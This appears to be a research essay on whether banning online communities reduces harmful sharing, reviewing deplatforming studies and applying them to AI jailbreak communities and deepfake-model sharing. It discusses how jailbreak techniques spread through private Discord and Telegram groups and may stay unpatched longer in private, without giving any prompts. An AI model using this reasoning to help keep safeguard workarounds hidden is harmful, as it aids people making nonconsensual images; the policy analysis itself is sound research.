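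One member of the Telegram group complained that too many people were using Grok openly under women's posts on X. The member said this would "destroy grok fakes" and that it "should be done in private groups". Millions of public pictures did attract journalists and regulators, and X limited Grok's public account within days. A workaround kept inside the group might have lasted much longer.

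## Does closing a community reduce the sharing?

Nobody seems to have measured whether closing a jailbreaking community reduces the sharing of jailbreaks. The nearest evidence comes from studies of deplatforming (banning a person or community from a platform), most of which concern sexual deepfakes, hate and harassment. In these studies, activity on the platform usually falls after a ban. It is harder to establish whether total activity falls, because banned activity can move elsewhere, which is called displacement.

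Reddit's ban of r/ChatGPTJailbreak would make a good test case. A researcher could match each account that posted there with a similar account in an AI community that stayed open, then follow both for several months. A before-and-after count wouldn't be enough, because the ban came a week before Christmas and AI companies keep patching their models and releasing new ones, which could also affect how much people share.

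The researcher would also have to follow the techniques beyond Reddit, since many of those in *PrompTrend* first appeared on Discord. Testing each technique on the same saved versions of several models would separate the effect of the ban from the effect of patches. The most useful figure would be how many people tried a technique before and after the ban, which only the AI companies could supply.

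A ban can affect four outcomes, which don't always change together. Activity on the host site may fall without total activity across all sites falling. The people who stay with the community may post more often or become more extreme. The community may also reach fewer newcomers, even if all its old members follow it to a new site. Most studies measure only two or three of these outcomes.

### The closure of MrDeepfakes

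The sexual deepfake forum MrDeepfakes closed on 5 May 2025, a week after the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines what happened on three other sites where people share such images. One is 4chan, and the researchers call the other two Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors.

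The researchers counted weekly posts and newly active contributors from November 2024 to September 2025, except on 4chan, where posters are anonymous and they counted only posts. To estimate what would have happened without the law and the closure, they compared each deepfake section with a weighted mix of ordinary pornography sections on the same site, choosing the mix that best matched its activity before the House vote. They estimated the effect as the gap that opened afterwards between the deepfake section and this "synthetic control". They repeated the calculation on the ordinary sections to see how often a gap that large appeared where the law and the closure should have had no effect.

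| Site and section | Posts | Contributors | When growth began | Extra posts a week after the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | 75,297 in a year | 10,941 | Mid-March, before the vote | 737 |
| Website B, AI-generated | 43,981 in a year | 3,715 | Mid-June | 103 |
| 4chan, adult requests | 496,531 in a year | Unknown | After the vote | 3,294 |
| MrDeepfakes | 48,734 in seven years | 1,880 | – | – |

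Website A's early start could mean that users anticipated the American law, but it also coincided with a deadline under the UK's Online Safety Act, and the study can't separate the two. On Website B, new contributors arrived soon after the vote, but posts dipped slightly before they rose. Two other sections there, "Fakes" and "Celebrities", showed no significant change. Users label their own posts, so some may have changed the labels.

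The 4chan result is the least certain. The site was offline from 14 to 25 April, just before the vote, and the comparison covered so few sections that a result this strong would occur by chance one time in ten. There is little doubt about what people wanted there, because the researchers read the text of 1,000 opening posts and classed 86.1% as requests for sexual deepfakes, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, coworkers and classmates.

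Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro report that each of the three sites recorded more posting and contributor activity in one year than MrDeepfakes had in seven. Their counts clearly support this for Website A. Website B's AI-generated section had fewer posts than MrDeepfakes. The site's count is higher only if "Fakes" or "Celebrities" is added, which may count some posts more than once because a post can appear in several sections. 4chan had ten times as many posts as MrDeepfakes, counting every reply, but nobody can count its contributors.

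The growth was also too large for displacement alone to explain. MrDeepfakes averaged about 134 posts a week over its lifetime, and Website A gained 737 a week. Website A gained about 111 newly active contributors a week, or roughly 2,560 over the 23 weeks after the vote, more than MrDeepfakes had on record in total. (Anyone who returned after two months' silence counted as newly active, so some people may appear twice.) Some visitors who had never posted on MrDeepfakes may have started posting elsewhere. Better image tools could also have produced much of the growth, and comparing deepfakes with ordinary genres wouldn't have revealed that. So the study is good evidence that the law and the closure did not suppress deepfakes on these sites, but weaker evidence that they caused the increase.

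It can't show that the law closed MrDeepfakes either. The site announced that a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn its service. Worry about the new law might well explain that, and the timing fits. But providers also drop customers for commercial reasons or because of bad publicity, and journalists were investigating the people behind the site that year. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated the vote and the closure as a single event and measured what followed on other sites, so their method couldn't show why the provider acted. They say the causal link is unconfirmed.

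The study also tested something closer to the announcement of a law than to a law in force. The duty to remove images began more than seven months after the study's data end, and there was no sign of removals on any of the three sites. A ban with active enforcement might have worked better.

MrDeepfakes was itself a product of displacement. It opened a week after Reddit banned r/deepfakes, an early community for the same material.

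### The models that moved to Hugging Face

Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people in May 2025. It cited pressure from payment processors and new legislation, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Most models on the site are adapters, small add-on files that adjust a general image model, for example to reproduce one person's appearance. An adapter is like a jailbreak technique in that people share it once and others use it to make any number of pictures.

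Users organised to save the banned models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The models broke Hugging Face's rules, but some stayed up for nearly five months despite several removal requests, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025).

The five thousand models known to have moved are roughly one in seven of the deepfake models Civitai had held. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) found over 34,000 models meant to produce images of identifiable people, nearly all of them on Civitai. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) reached a similar total with different data, classing about 15% of the site's 221,304 adapters as deepfake adapters.

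That could still have been enough for most users, if the rescue's organisers saved the popular models first. People had also downloaded these models more than 15 million times by then, and the ban couldn't remove those copies. It did remove a single large catalogue that beginners could search. Nobody seems to have measured whether people made fewer deepfakes afterwards, so the effect of losing the catalogue is unknown.

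Researchers later found models that had survived deletion. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined sexual image models that 4chan users were sharing, almost all of them through one archive site. Of the models on that archive, 63.0% had disappeared from their original host at least once and were still available through other links. The sample couldn't include models that had vanished completely, so this figure isn't the share of deleted models that survive. If the archive closed, most of the links would break at once, at least until somebody built another.

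Moving to a general-purpose host may even have helped some users, because Hugging Face lets people run models in a web browser without installing anything. AI Forensics found tools there that could make sexual deepfakes, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*.

### Activity on the host

Research on hateful communities is older, and some of it has better comparison groups. In 2015 Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate, which mocked overweight people and had over 150,000 subscribers, and r/CoonTown, a smaller racist community. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) studied everyone who had posted at least five times in either community, and matched each with a user of similar communities whose account had a similar age, score and number of posts.

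| Group | Stopped posting on Reddit | Deleted their account |
|---|---|---|
| r/fatpeoplehate members | 21.2% | 12.0% |
| Their matches | 10.5% | 11.2% |
| r/CoonTown members | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| Their matches | 15.7% | 13.4% |

The members who stayed on Reddit used at least 80% less hate speech. They posted about as much as before, after accounting for a decline also seen among matched comparison users. Many became more active in other Reddit communities, where hate speech did not rise significantly. Some founded replacement communities, which either died out within weeks or were banned by Reddit.

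The 80% figure is probably too high. The researchers detected hate speech by searching for words typical of the two banned communities, so a member who replaced the community's slang with ordinary insults would appear to have reformed. The result for neighbouring communities is still encouraging, because members could easily have taken their slang there.

Reddit banned about 2,000 communities at once in June 2020. In *The Great Ban*, Cima, Trujillo and colleagues (2024) followed 16,828 regular commenters from 15 of the largest, from seven months before the ban to seven months after it. Of these users, 15.6% left Reddit, and the rest became 6.6% less toxic on average, according to software that scores how rude or abusive a comment is. In 14 of the 15 communities, the people who left had been more toxic than those who stayed.

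This study had no comparison group, which is an important limitation. In 2015, between 10% and 16% of the matched users stopped posting even though their communities had not been banned. Cima and colleagues chose people who had commented every month and were probably less likely to leave, but some of the 15.6% would surely have left anyway. The second half of 2020 also included a US presidential election, which could have affected how people argued.

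Former members can also bring a new site's habits back with them. *Spillover of Antisocial Behavior from Fringe Platforms* (Russo, Verginer and colleagues, 2022) compared people who used both Reddit and a banned community's new site with similar former members who used only Reddit. The banned communities were r/The_Donald (pro-Trump), r/GenderCritical (opposed to transgender rights) and r/Incels (a misogynistic community of men who say they can't find partners). After the bans, toxicity on Reddit rose by 20% to 41% more among those who used both sites, depending on the community.

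Those people chose to join the new site, so they may already have been changing in ways the matching did not account for. Russo and colleagues also found that toxicity rose among former members who used only Reddit, whereas Cima and colleagues found a small fall after the 2020 bans. The two teams selected different users and scored their comments with different software. It therefore seems clearer that bans make some members leave than that they make the remaining members more civil.

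The equivalent for jailbreaking would be someone who learns a new technique in a private Discord server and then posts it, or an invitation to the server, in an ordinary AI community on Reddit. A moderator could remove that post, but closing the original community would not have prevented it.

### Total activity across sites

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) studies two Reddit communities, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, that moved to websites set up by their own leaders. Reddit banned r/Incels in November 2017 and stopped most members of r/The_Donald from posting in February 2020. The researchers had no comparison community. They fitted one trend line to the 120 days before each intervention and another to the 120 days after, and measured the break between them.

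After the moves to new sites, daily posts dropped by 55% of their earlier average for The_Donald and by 73% for Incels. But these figures compare each new site's starting level with the level projected from the old community's trend, and r/Incels had been growing fast. The raw totals in the same paper are very different.

| Community | Accounts, 120 days before | Accounts, 120 days after | Posts and comments before | Posts and comments after |
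|---|---|---|---|---|
| The_Donald | 80,002 | 38,510 | 2,954,705 | 2,670,797 |
| Incels | 18,088 | 2,270 | 358,053 | 410,903 |

After the bans, The_Donald lost about half its accounts but only 10% of its posts, while Incels lost 87% of its accounts but wrote 15% more. The bans don't explain all of this, because the Reddit data have gaps and the protests after the killing of George Floyd in May 2020 increased activity on The_Donald's new site. But the bans still seem to have reduced the number of participants far more than the amount they wrote.

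Other communities moved to Voat, a site much like Reddit but with few rules, which closed in December 2020. In *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (September 2026), Ahmed counted activity in the matching Voat communities for 90 days before and after several Reddit bans. Fat-shaming posts and comments on Voat rose from 180 to 46,750 after Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate. Activity in a Voat community for the QAnon conspiracy theory rose from 3,727 to 36,051 after Reddit banned r/GreatAwakening.

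The first increase was 260-fold, but the Voat community still absorbed only a small part of the activity Reddit lost. According to Chandrasekharan and colleagues, r/fatpeoplehate produced about 1.2 million posts and comments between January and its ban on 10 June. At that rate it would have produced about 680,000 in another 90 days, so the Voat community carried about 7% of the old traffic. The two datasets may not count activity in the same way, and some members will have gone to other sites.

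Ahmed also tested whether talk about moving is a useful measure of movement. After the r/fatpeoplehate ban, such talk fell from 3.81% of the Voat community's posts to 0.56%, even though the community was growing. Four out of five posts flagged by a keyword search for talk about moving were false matches, and the search missed 87% of the real ones. The study had no comparison group, relied on one person for all the manual sorting, and didn't track individual users. Despite these limits, it gives reason for caution about the early reports of people leaving r/ChatGPTJailbreak for Discord, because talk about moving may be a poor measure of how many people move.

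Displaced users can also change the communities they move to. Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues (2025), in *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities*, studied six Voat communities for subjects such as gaming and funny pictures. Active users peaked at 11,267 just after Reddit's 2015 ban, then settled at 2,000 to 3,000. Toxicity doubled over the years, although in most months fewer than 5% of the newcomers became central members. The researchers counted everyone who arrived after a ban as a newcomer, whether or not they came from a banned community, so they can't say how much of the change the bans caused.

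Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members organise harassment campaigns, was harder to shut down because it ran its own website. After one such campaign in August 2022, the victim started a public effort to get the forum taken offline. Cloudflare, which protected the site from attacks, dropped it on 3 September, and several other internet companies followed. The forum went offline for a week in September and another week in October.

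Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023), in *No Easy Way Out*, compared the forum before and after 3 September, using data from July to December. Posts, active users and visits each fell by about half. During the outages many members moved to Telegram, and at times the forum and its Telegram channels together had more messages than the forum alone had before. Most of these members returned once the forum was back. The forum's main rival gained no significant activity, which suggests that members wanted their own community back rather than just any place to harass people.

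The forum's operator found new suppliers, built his own protection against attacks and told members where to go. Activity returned to its old level some time after the study period. Vu and colleagues conclude that cutting off a site's suppliers is unlikely to be very effective while its key maintainers are still free to work.

### Intensity among those who stay

Communities that lose most of their members often look more intense afterwards, but the average number of posts per member can rise without anyone posting more. On the new Incels site, the average account wrote about 181 posts in 120 days, compared with 20 on Reddit. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues matched usernames across the two sites and found that the people who moved had already been unusually active, and that on average they posted less after the move. The average rose because the casual members had dropped out.

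After the ban, the most active 25% of the matched users posted around a quarter as much as before, while the least active 25% posted more. Part of that pattern would appear without any ban, because people selected for being unusually active in one period tend to be less active later.

Hostility increased in one of the two communities. Among The_Donald posts that mentioned favourite targets such as Democrats or leftists, the share that software rated as toxic rose by 0.9 percentage points, a 42% increase. The Incels community showed no significant change. At Kiwi Farms, people who joined after the disruption were two to two and a half times as toxic in their first two weeks, then gradually came to resemble older members.

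The average can also hide a small group that reacts badly. After the 2020 bans, 5% of the users Cima and colleagues followed became over 70% more toxic, even though average toxicity fell. If a ban annoyed one skilled jailbreaker in twenty enough to work harder, that could matter more than the other nineteen losing interest.

### Reach to newcomers

Bans seem to reduce recruitment, at least after the initial publicity. Between the trend lines before and after the ban, the number of new members a day dropped by about 78 for The_Donald, or 30% of its earlier average, and by about 215 for Incels. Reddit can get part of this effect without closing a community by quarantining it, which puts a warning page in front of it and removes it from Reddit's search results and front page. Earlier research that Ahmed cites found that quarantines sharply reduced recruitment but barely changed how existing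 members behaved.

The best evidence on reach is about individuals rather than communities. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024) examines 165 bans of 101 influencers. It compares influencers who had just been banned with influencers who would be banned later, a sensible way to find a similar group. A year after a ban, Google searches for the influencer were 63% lower than they would otherwise have been, and visits to their Wikipedia page were 43% lower. Temporary bans also reduced attention.

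These measures cover the whole internet, so they are likely to pick up activity that moves to another site. But they suit influencers, who depend on people remembering their names, better than jailbreaks. Someone looking for a jailbreak usually searches for the result they want and doesn't care who wrote it.

Publicity about a ban can briefly draw more people to a community. When Cloudflare dropped Kiwi Farms, worldwide searches for the forum rose sevenfold and visits doubled for a short time. Nearly 1,500 new people posted there by the end of the year. Curious people could similarly learn from a well-publicised ban of a jailbreaking community that working jailbreaks exist and where the members have gone.

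### Do these results apply to techniques?

A hateful community does much of its harm through what its members post, so fewer posts and a smaller audience are fairly direct signs of less harm. A jailbreak technique is different because one person can copy it in full, and it works as well for a group of twelve as for a forum of 200,000. Posts could fall by 90% while the best available jailbreak remained just as effective.

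The community also needs only a few skilled authors. About half of the core members at Kiwi Farms stayed. If five expert jailbreakers each had the same even chance of staying, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would stay is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. With the 28 persistent accounts that Shen and colleagues found in 2023, it would be practically certain that at least one would stay. The chance is lower if all the experts depend on one server or organiser, or if the host bans them individually.

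An expert who remains after a community closes might be able to do less than before, because a smaller audience would test fewer new prompts. Some hobbyists post for recognition and may stop when few people are watching. These losses matter more for jailbreaks than for hate speech, because somebody has to revise a jailbreak technique after each patch. However, software can now do some of the testing.

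Casual users probably depend much more on easy discovery. At Kiwi Farms about 87% of them left, although the forum kept its name and came back at its main address. When a jailbreaking community moves from Reddit to a private Discord server, its readers have to hear about the server and get an invitation. Some will give up, and others will rephrase their requests themselves or try a model with a weaker filter. Studies of hate communities can't show how many will do this, because those communities had no equivalent of a weaker chatbot.

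So the value of a ban depends partly on who does the harm. If many casual users are making fake nudes of classmates, a ban that makes the technique harder to find could spare many victims, even if every expert still has it. But keeping a technique from casual users does little to stop a few determined people who want help with a serious cyberattack.

A smaller audience may also keep a technique working for longer, because the AI company takes longer to notice it. Suppose a ban reduces daily use by 87%, the share of casual users who left Kiwi Farms. Total use would be the same if the technique lasted about 7.7 times as long (1 ÷ 0.13), for example 15 weeks in private instead of two weeks in public. That is possible, since the "Anarchy" prompts of 2023 took slightly longer than 15 weeks to get from Discord to the public websites. But an AI company with good records of its own would probably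 notice much sooner.
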